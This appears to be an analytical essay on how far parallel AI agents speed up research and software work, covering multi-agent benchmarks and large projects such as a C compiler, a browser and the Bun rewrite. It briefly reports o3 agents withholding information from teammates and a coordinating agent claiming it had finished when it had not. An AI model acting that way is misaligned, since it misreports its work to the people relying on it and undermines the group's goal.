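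A chain of thought is a way around this limit. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens goes through its layers 10,000 times in sequence. Copies of the model cannot divide those passes among themselves if each pass depends on the last, so Liu and colleagues recommend investing in faster processors as well as more processors.

The theory doesn't establish how much research is serial. The definition covers the hardest cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most cases people meet in practice may be easier to divide. An approximate answer may also be enough. Engineers rarely need to know where every particle in a gas will be, for instance. The theory also assumes a known method. When nobody knows which method will work, as with Nelson's fighter designs, trying several at once is useful even if each is a long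 series of steps.

### When checking takes longer than thinking

Most of these experiments use problems with known answers or tests that run quickly. In research, checking an idea can take much longer than having it. Suppose a model proposes new materials, 1% of which would work, and a laboratory needs a week to make and test each one. If the laboratory tests one at a time, it will need about 100 weeks on average to find one that works, however quickly the model produces proposals.

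A quick preliminary check would help much more than additional proposals. If a computer simulation could reject 90% of the bad materials without losing any good ones, about one in 11 of those left would work, and the average search would fall to 11 weeks. Longer reasoning could have a similar effect if it made each proposal more likely to succeed, and a day of extra computing adds little delay when the test takes a week.

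Slow checking also weakens sequential methods, which depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. Repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by nine when they did not. Researchers working on an open question must wait for an experiment or another researcher to check their answers.

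The better method then depends on how many tests can run at once. A laboratory with a hundred test rigs could try a hundred designs in a week and use the results to choose a second batch, like Scherer's trials spread over two periods. With only one rig, testing ten independent designs would take as long as ten rounds of improving one design, and the improvement rounds would usually be the better choice.

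## Experiments on AI: teams of agents and divided roles

The previous section covered repeated attempts at a whole problem, with no communication between them. Agents can also divide a problem, check each other's work and take different roles, as people in a laboratory do. Whether this helps depends heavily on the task, and in many tests so far a single agent has done at least as well as a team.

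### One agent against a small team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They compared five ways of organising the work:

- One agent works alone.
- Three independent agents work without any contact, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A coordinator gives work to three other agents, checks what they return and combines it.
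- Three agents discuss the task as equals over three rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but the other agents can also contact each other directly.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement. The table gives the average results for three of the five arrangements.

| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Change with three independent agents | Change with a coordinator |
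|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

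Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are largely separate. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn, and in Kim and colleagues' example, it searched too narrowly.

The Minecraft tasks have a longer chain of dependent steps and less work to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although any agent could do both instantly. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

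Kim and colleagues set out to give every arrangement the same computing budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, but some of their figures don't fit this. They report that a single agent and a team with a coordinator succeeded almost equally often, but that the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured teams, which would probably have done worse with the same number of tokens as a single agent.

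The independent agents did badly partly because nothing selected the best of their answers. Repeated sampling uses a vote or a test to pick one answer, but this system passed along all three, so a good answer could come with two bad ones. The result is therefore weak evidence against parallel attempts when a reliable program can check the answers.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53% of the time. The figure for independent agents is hard to interpret, since those agents did not coordinate at all.

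The failure rates differ much less. Independent agents failed at 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the rate of a single agent. Teams with a coordinator failed at 54%, almost the same rate as a single agent.

A coordinator seems to catch some kinds of mistake. Single agents overlooked something they had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases, and a coordinator reduced this to about 8%. But too much communication introduced new mistakes. Misread messages, conflicting assignments or similar failures occurred in 12.4% of cases in the hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in teams with only a coordinator.

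### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. They fitted a formula that predicts success rates from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. One term multiplies the single agent's success rate by a measure of team size. Its coefficient is negative, so the predicted effect of adding agents falls as the single agent's success rate rises, and becomes negative above about 45%.

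The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the 260 combinations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the probability of getting such a strong effect by chance rose from 0.4% to 10.5%. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, because another term, the single agent's success rate by itself, passes the stricter test. But that term is positive, so it shows that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents, not that the teams' advantage fades.

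Arithmetic also explains part of the pattern. The largest possible relative gain over a single agent is 186% if that agent solves 35% of tasks, but only 11% if it solves 90%. Chance contributes too, because a team looks better by comparison when the single agent happens to score too low. The software and command-line benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so individual scores could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

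I would treat 45% as a rough description of these benchmarks rather than a property of teams. Better models will exceed 45% on today's tasks, but people will then give them harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail more than half the time.

The formula also accounts for only about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373) on combinations left out of the fitting. A simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little.

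Choosing the best arrangement is easier than predicting its exact score. The formula correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice, though it had been fitted to other results on the same benchmarks.

### Whether stronger models change the result

The strongest models tested from the three developers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models on the web benchmark. For all three, the formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best.

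| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

On this benchmark, the best kind of team raised the original nine models' average success rate by 9.2%. The two Gemini models gained much more from teamwork, so a newer model doesn't necessarily gain less. The table overstates the gains somewhat, because the best of four teams was chosen after the results were known, and with 100 questions chance can easily move a score by five percentage points.

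Kim, Gu and colleagues published the journal version in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a title that states the main conclusion. The word "can" is important because the newer models with the same general ability score gained very different amounts from collaboration. All twelve models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which were used in some of the experiments on repeated attempts.

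### Agents that withhold help

Dividing work helps only if agents pass on what the others need. Agents working for one organisation don't compete for credit as scientists do, so we might expect them to share information freely.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this with a simple office game. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds, and each started with a different share of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Agents could request information, send it and submit finished tasks. Sending was free, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue.

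A simple program that always requested, shared and submitted as soon as possible finished 204 tasks. Ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 161, or 79% as many. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% of the program's total and OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, but o3, a more capable OpenAI model, reached only 17%. Across the eight models tested, general ability had almost no relationship to the number of tasks finished, although eight models are too few to rule one out.

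To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when the system answered every request automatically, but only 15% when the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them. So o3 could work out what to ask for and when to submit, but it often failed to send what others needed. The o3 agents mentioned withholding information or using it to bargain in 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

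The test doesn't separate the two problems perfectly. With automatic requests, o3-mini fell from 50% to 17%, which would not happen if automation only removed an obstacle. Perhaps the automatic requests gave the agents too many messages, or disrupted exchanges they would have arranged themselves.

A small bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output. Explicit instructions to request everything needed, answer requests and submit at once doubled GPT-5-mini's output. These losses therefore seem to come from how developers trained and instructed the models, and better training might remove them. But the results show that giving identical copies a common goal doesn't guarantee that they cooperate, so Sotala's idea of building minds without self-interest would take deliberate work.

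Programming agents have similar trouble. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that one model working alone does better than two agents sharing the work. Diyi Yang, the senior author of the underlying study, says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs, and attributes this to a lack of social skill, not of coding skill.

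### Types of failure

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of multi-agent systems and identified 14 types of failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of research on the limitations of agents, describes the three groups these failures fall into. Some come from the specification, for example when an agent has unclear instructions about its role or when to stop. Others come from misalignment between agents, as when one ignores another's findings. The rest are verification failures, in which the team accepts a wrong result or finishes without checking its result.

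Only the misalignment between agents is specific to teams. A lone agent can also misunderstand vague instructions or forget to check its work, so a count of failures in multi-agent systems doesn't show how many of them a single agent would have avoided. Albayaydh and colleagues also point out that researchers on multi-agent systems identified communication and coordination as central difficulties decades before language models existed. Agents now receive their roles and messages in ordinary language, which is new and leaves more room for misunderstanding than a formal protocol does.

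### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues tested two models with between one and nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With a coordinator, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less beyond five agents, and without one it peaked at a smaller number. Gunther's law predicts this pattern, in which extra workers help at first and then reduce performance.

A fixed budget makes the decline almost inevitable. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of n agents takes

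T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response. For ten agents this gives about 157 turns. If the whole team has 4,800 tokens, each turn gets about 31, enough for a sentence or two. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which leaves about 670 tokens for each.

Kim and colleagues argue that with more than three or four agents, each can do too little reasoning, though this is hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.0 Flash performing best with seven. The more important limitation is that the experiments divide a fixed computing budget among the agents, so they don't show what a larger budget would add. A company that doubles its number of agents will usually give them more computing power too.

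Yadav and colleagues came closer to that situation when they repeated their office game with 20 agents. Each agent still had its own turns and its own two tasks, so the available work grew with the team. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 1.8 times as many tasks as with ten agents, and Claude Sonnet 4 finished 1.5 times as many. DeepSeek-R1 finished 82 instead of 84, although its results varied widely from run to run. Relative to the simple program at the same team size, six of the eight models did worse with 20 agents than with ten. The two that did slightly better, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, had the lowest output to begin with.

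Gemini 2.5 Pro's output fell from 79% to 73% of the program's. Yadav and colleagues report a much steeper fall in efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2%, but those two figures measure different things. The 99.8% is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had all the information, while the 73.2% matches the number of finished tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could finish. The smaller fall is therefore the fairer comparison. Part of the loss came from extra communication, since the agents sent 4.3 messages per task instead of 3.1.

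In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) used between one and 32 agents to build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. All the agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2. Tokens per agent fell until there were around eight agents, which Wu and colleagues describe as the efficient size, and then rose.

That conclusion depends on tokens per agent, which is an odd measure because the total number of tokens rose throughout. Tokens per agent can fall just because a fixed number of tokens is divided among more agents. Suppose a team of n agents uses 64 + 10n + n² thousand tokens, where 64 is for planning the project and n² is for communication.

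| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 8 | 208,000 | 26,000 |
| 32 | 1,408,000 | 44,000 |

Each agent uses the fewest tokens when there are eight, but the application then costs nearly three times as much as with one agent. The extra cost could be justified if eight agents produce better software or finish it sooner, but tokens per agent don't measure quality or speed.

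### Assigned roles against one all-round agent

Most of these teams had no real specialists, because their agents were copies of one model and a role such as architect or tester was only a different set of instructions. Instructions don't give a copy any skill that the others lack, so the gains Smith attributed to practice don't apply. Roles might still prevent agents from duplicating work, and they can keep irrelevant details out of each agent's limited context.

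Wu and colleagues tested divided roles with a "surgical team" of agents, named after a way of organising programmers that Fred Brooks described. Each agent has its own job, such as design or testing, and deals mainly with a coordinator. On five web applications, the surgical team completed 84% of the required functions on average, while MetaGPT, an earlier system that also assigns roles, completed 51%. However, the surgical team used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long, so the extra computing may explain much of the difference.

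Wu and colleagues also compared the surgical team with Claude Code, which they treat as a single agent that does the whole job. This comparison is closer to a test of specialists against a generalist.

| Application | Claude Code: functions completed | Surgical team: functions completed | Claude Code: seconds | Surgical team: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday reminder | 71.0% | 80.0% | 126 | 125 |
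| Equipment borrowing | 92.5% | 100.0% | 137 | 147 |
| Online shop | 87.1% | 87.1% | 161 | 172 |
| Inventory management | 84.8% | 87.2% | 225 | 463 |
| Commodity inventory | 74.6% | 74.3% | 149 | 167 |
| Average | 82.0% | 85.7% | 160 | 215 |

A difference of 3.7 percentage points over five applications could easily be chance. The surgical team was also slower on four of the five, so dividing the work did not shorten the time to a result. The published averages show that the two systems used similar numbers of tokens, but those averages include a figure that is hard to believe. Both systems reportedly used 1,174 tokens for inventory management, although Claude Code produced 1,070 lines of working code.

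Neither comparison isolates the effect of roles, because the systems also differed in their prompts and in how agents communicated. A cleaner experiment would keep the model, the messages and the budget the same and change only whether the agents have roles. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela (2026) did control the budget, though they tested teams in general rather than roles. They found that single agents outperform teams on questions that require several linked facts when both have the same number of tokens for thinking. This fits the Minecraft results, since each fact depends on the one before.

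### Mixed teams

Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same things, so a team of different models might do better. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web benchmark. The seven with a coordinator all did worse than a team made up only of the stronger model, by 12.6 percentage points on average. The six teams of equals averaged two points better than a team of only the stronger model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

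A Claude Sonnet 3.7 coordinator with Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers answered 42% of the questions. In one place, Kim and colleagues describe this as 31% better than a team of only the stronger model, which scored 32%. In another, they describe it as one point worse than such a team, which scored 43%. Because the result depends on the baseline, it would be premature to claim that mixing Claude models helps.

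With all three developers' models, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers. The differences were only two to five points, but they are relevant to the idea that an expensive model could plan while cheap ones do the rest. A GPT-5 coordinator with GPT-5 nano workers scored 19%, compared with 34% when all the agents were GPT-5. De Prony's arrangement worked because his calculators only had to add and subtract, whereas searching the web for obscure facts is evidently not routine enough for the cheap model.

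These experiments provide little evidence about the value of different ways of thinking, because 12 of the 13 teams mixed a stronger and a weaker model from the same developer. The remaining team, in which a Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinator directed GPT-5 workers, scored 17%, about half the score of a team using either model alone. One result is not enough to explain why, but it suggests that models from different developers may have trouble working together.

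### How alike different models are

Using models from different developers also adds less variety than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across developers.

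More accurate models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are presumably on misleading questions that most solvers would get wrong in the same way. This may explain part of the similarity between different models' mistakes. The similarity is still a problem for a team that uses one model to check another, because the checker is likely to miss the same mistakes.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose n agents each estimate a number, and all are equally accurate. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the n estimates is then as accurate as the average of

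n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 3.3. No number of agents can exceed 1/ρ, which here is also about 3.3. The 60% agreement on wrong answers is a different measure and can't be put into the formula directly, but a large team of similar models would run into the same limit. The limit applies to combining opinions on one question, not to agents that each work on a different one.

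Models also respond similarly to questions with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. If agents chose research approaches this way, hundreds of agents might explore only a few approaches. However, the models were not told to differ from each other. A shared list could keep agents from choosing the same approaches, if a person or a model can come up with a varied list.

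### More agents on one research problem

None of the experiments above measures how much sooner agents solve a research problem when more of them work on it. Kim and colleagues mostly divided a fixed budget, Yadav and colleagues added tasks along with agents, and Wu and colleagues counted tokens. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that few benchmarks test long tasks on which several agents work together while each sees only part of the situation.

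In July 2026, Trammell proposed raising the number of agents working on a fixed research problem. His example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Each improvement has a clear measure and takes minutes to test, so the contest avoids some of the delays that slow most research.

Such an experiment could estimate λ, the parallelisation exponent, in a way that economic history cannot. Suppose that one agent needs 30 days to halve the training time, while ten agents starting from the same program need six. Both have made the same progress, so fishing out has made the problem harder for both to the same degree and drops out of the comparison. In the idea production function, the time needed to reach a given level of technology is proportional to S^(−λ), where S is research effort. Therefore

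10^λ = 30/6 = 5, so λ ≈ 0.70.

The estimate of λ would depend on how many chips the agents had for testing their ideas. If ten agents shared one agent's chips, they would have to queue, and λ would partly measure the shortage of chips. If each agent had its own, λ would measure the return on agents and equipment together, as most economic estimates do. Running the experiment both ways would show how much of the loss came from waiting for chips and how much from duplicated work.

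The experimenters would also have to repeat each run several times, because one lucky idea could decide the result. People have published many of the best improvements to the speedrun, and a model may have seen them in training. Ten agents that remember the same published ideas would duplicate each other's work more than ten that had to find new ones, or they might finish so quickly that the experimenters learned nothing about research. A new problem with an equally clear measure of progress would be a better test.

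## What large numbers of AI agents have done in practice

The largest team in the controlled experiments had 32 agents, but software companies have put hundreds to work on a single project. The people who ran three large projects in 2026 have published detailed accounts of how the agents divided the work and what held them up. They all worked for companies that sell AI models or tools. None of them repeated their project with a single agent, so nobody can calculate a speed-up.

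| Project | Agents at once | Time | Code produced | What the agents could check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 lines | Existing tests and another compiler |
| Web browser | Hundreds | About 1 week | Over 1 million lines | Specifications for browsers |
| Bun, translated into another language | Up to 64 | 11 days | About 1 million lines | The original program and its tests |

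### A C compiler and the bug that stopped 16 agents

A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the language C, for just under $20,000. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software that managed the code made the second choose another.

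This worked well at first because Carlini had collected test suites with hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small program and tried to get it to compile.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

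Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler. In each trial, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its share correctly. If it failed, an agent could narrow down the fault by having GCC compile some of those files too. Halving the new compiler's share each time would find one bad file among 1,024 in ten rounds. This gave the agents different files to work on, and they found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both of two particular files, and finding these took a further search.

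The agents had to fix the kernel bugs one at a time only because their way of testing the compiler did not let them get past the first bug to reach the others. A better test removed this constraint. Some research steps may also have to be done in order only because of how the work is tested, though researchers seldom have anything like GCC to compare their results with.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback the agents received. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. He also gave some agents permanent roles. One agent merged duplicate code, because models often write a function that already exists elsewhere in the program.

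More agents would probably not have made the compiler much better. Carlini tried hard to fix its remaining faults and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. GCC produces more efficient programs even with all its optimisations switched off. One piece of code for starting Linux on a PC must fit into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took more than 60, so GCC still compiles that code. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

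Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers and languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarises Lattner's argument that AI is automating the writing of code, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

### Hundreds of agents on one browser

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had far more agents build a web browser. Its engineer Wilson Lin wanted to know whether ten times as much computing power could produce ten times as much useful work. He describes the project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and gives more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

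The first team had no leader. The agents shared a file that listed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock this file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them did only as much work as one to three normally would. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected any change based on an out-of-date copy of the file. The agents spent less time waiting, but they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

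Lin next tried putting one agent in charge. It had to plan, hand out tasks, check on workers, review their code and merge it, which was too much for it. It would pause at random, do the work itself, or announce that it had finished when it had not.

In the final design, a planner that writes no code divides the project and can appoint other planners for parts of it. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends a single report to the planner that set the task. Workers never contact each other, which avoids most of the communication that Brooks warned about. If 500 agents all coordinated with each other, there would be 124,750 pairs, but if each reports to one planner, there are only 499 links.

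Checking also slowed the agents down. At first, one agent merged and checked the work of hundreds of others, and Lin removed it because it held up the rest. He also dropped a rule that every change had to leave the whole program free of errors. Under that rule, a single typing mistake could stop every agent, and many would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. It was faster to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and have an agent clean up a copy before each release, although the clean-up still delays the release.

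The agents also competed for hardware. Hundreds of them compiling code on one machine overloaded its disk. In a later run, the agents reorganised the browser into many self-contained parts. They then spent much less time waiting for the compiler, and the system worked several times as fast.

At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes to the code an hour. Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents, while a Cursor engineer told Willison that the peak was about 2,000 at once. According to Lin, the number of tokens the system produced rose in proportion to its size. Token output measures how busy the agents were, but Lin did not test how much sooner a larger team could bring the browser to a given standard.

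Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor's researchers found the agents could mostly work together for days without losing direction. But Cursor never intended anyone outside the company to use the browser. The structure of its first version could not be extended into a full browser, and agents put a lot of work into obscure features because they were told to implement the specifications but not which parts mattered. Poor instructions waste more work when hundreds of agents follow them. Lin blames the people who wrote the instructions.

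Cursor's agents also spent more than three weeks moving part of the company's own software from one programming framework to another. The result passed automated checks but still needed careful review. The Decoder lists other projects that were unfinished at the time, including a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million lines of code and a copy of Excel with 1.6 million, though line counts are weak evidence of how well the programs work.

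### Translating Bun in 11 days

The strongest of the three examples is Bun, a program that runs and tests software written in JavaScript and that developers download more than 22 million times a month. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) explains how he had Claude translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler catches many of these mistakes. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

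The translation was easy to divide because the original code already showed what each part had to do. That code was in 1,448 files, and an agent could translate one file by reading it, without waiting for the others to be translated. Bun's tests, which make about a million separate checks, are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions.

Sumner prepared the work before dividing it. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express patterns from one language in the other, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for the other agents. More agents worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner then tried the method on three files.

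Even so, the first full run went wrong within about two minutes. Agents working in the same copy of the code used commands that hid or deleted each other's unfinished changes. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy, so Sumner banned those commands and eventually used four copies with 16 agents each.

The agents wrote the whole translation in about two days, but none of it worked yet, according to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents could again divide among themselves. They worked in groups of four, in which one agent fixed errors, two looked for faults in the fixes, and one applied the corrections, so only 16 of the 64 agents were writing fixes at any time. According to the article, this stage took about 12 hours.

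Most of the remaining time went on getting the tests to pass. In the first full test run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half after that, but Windows took longer, and the last failures on all systems disappeared on 14 May. Doubling the number of agents might have halved the two days of writing, but that alone would have cut the total only from 11 days to ten.

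Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. If so, the translation took about a thirty-third of the time, but this compares AI with people and doesn't show how much faster many agents are than one. The translation also relied on the original program and its tests, which people had worked on for years. The 11 days exclude later security reviews and repairs. The new code was available for testing but was not yet the official release when Sumner published his account on 8 July, eight weeks after adopting it.

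The new version works outside the tests. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used it since June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the tool. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always carried out an instruction inside one check, but Rust left both the check and the instruction out of the finished program. Such a line can easily look correct to an agent comparing the two versions.

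### Research with and without a score

In all three software projects, people could specify fairly precisely what the agents had to achieve. This is rare in research, but some research problems have a numerical score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment on one such problem, in which Claude agents worked in parallel to study how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed their own experiments and shared their findings.

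The scale ran from the weak model's performance on its own to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing.

If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents worked ten times as many hours. One agent would have needed more than a month to do 800 hours of work, so running several at once saved time, but the comparison does not separate the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of using Claude at all. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so they made less progress on the underlying problem than on the score.

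Agents have done less well on questions that only an expert can judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Mathematics lies between the two, because a program can check a proof but cannot judge whether it is interesting. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had not made public. Many include proofs in Lean, the language the Equational Theories Project used, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 14 years to check them all. The release is good evidence of high throughput, but it does not show how long any one result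 took or whether more copies of the model would have found it sooner.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Many more agents work inside AI companies, where outsiders can see less of what they do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on this. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

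Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and did none fully autonomously. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that the company based the ratings on its own records, including messages between staff.

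Neither the 30,000 agents nor the 26% is a measure of speed. The agents may be working on thousands of unrelated tasks, which would raise only throughput. As for the 26%, suppose that this work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before. The whole would then go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other 74%, or smaller, because people spend time supervising.

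METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the question from outside in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic gave it access to internal evidence but, before publication, removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain how to put it together, so better access for outsiders would not settle the matter by itself.

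### More code than finished products

Anthropic's code output has risen much more than its estimated productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day to the company's software as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high. It has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development.

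Part of the difference may come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer who supervised it thought the job would have taken a person four years. The repairs were useful, but that extra work did not necessarily make the next model arrive four years sooner.

Studies of other software developers also find that AI increases activity more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. At the upper end, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research, which is some evidence that the extra activity did not make releases larger or better.

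### Human review

Someone has to review new code before it is used, and AI has sped up writing code far more than reviewing it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is already the bottleneck at the company, as Amdahl's law would predict.

Suppose an engineer needs four hours to write a feature and a colleague needs one hour to review it. If agents write it instantly, the total time falls from five hours to one, a speed-up of five. But if the agents use four times as much code for the same feature, the review takes four hours and the speed-up is only 1.25.

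*Agentic Code Review*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, describes a similar pattern in data from GitClear, a company that analyses programmers' work. Developers who used AI produced about four times as much code but delivered only around 12% more value. GitClear's Bill Harding acknowledges that part of the 12% is due to stronger developers being more likely to use AI.

A hundred people can review a hundred code changes at once, but companies cannot copy reviewers as they can copy agents. R&D World quotes a second-hand account of an insurance company whose review process began to break down after its output rose from about 150,000 to 800,000 lines of code a week.

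A shortage of reviewers can delay individual results even while total output rises. If a company's reviewers can handle 60 changes a day and agents increase the number submitted from 50 to 100, the company finishes 60 changes a day instead of 50, but the queue grows by 40 a day. After ten days, 400 changes are waiting, and a new one waits nearly a week for review.

One response is to accept fewer changes. The developer Armin Ronacher describes a project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from people it trusts. As an alternative, he considers having AI review code as it writes it, so that people see only code that has passed the strictest possible automatic review.

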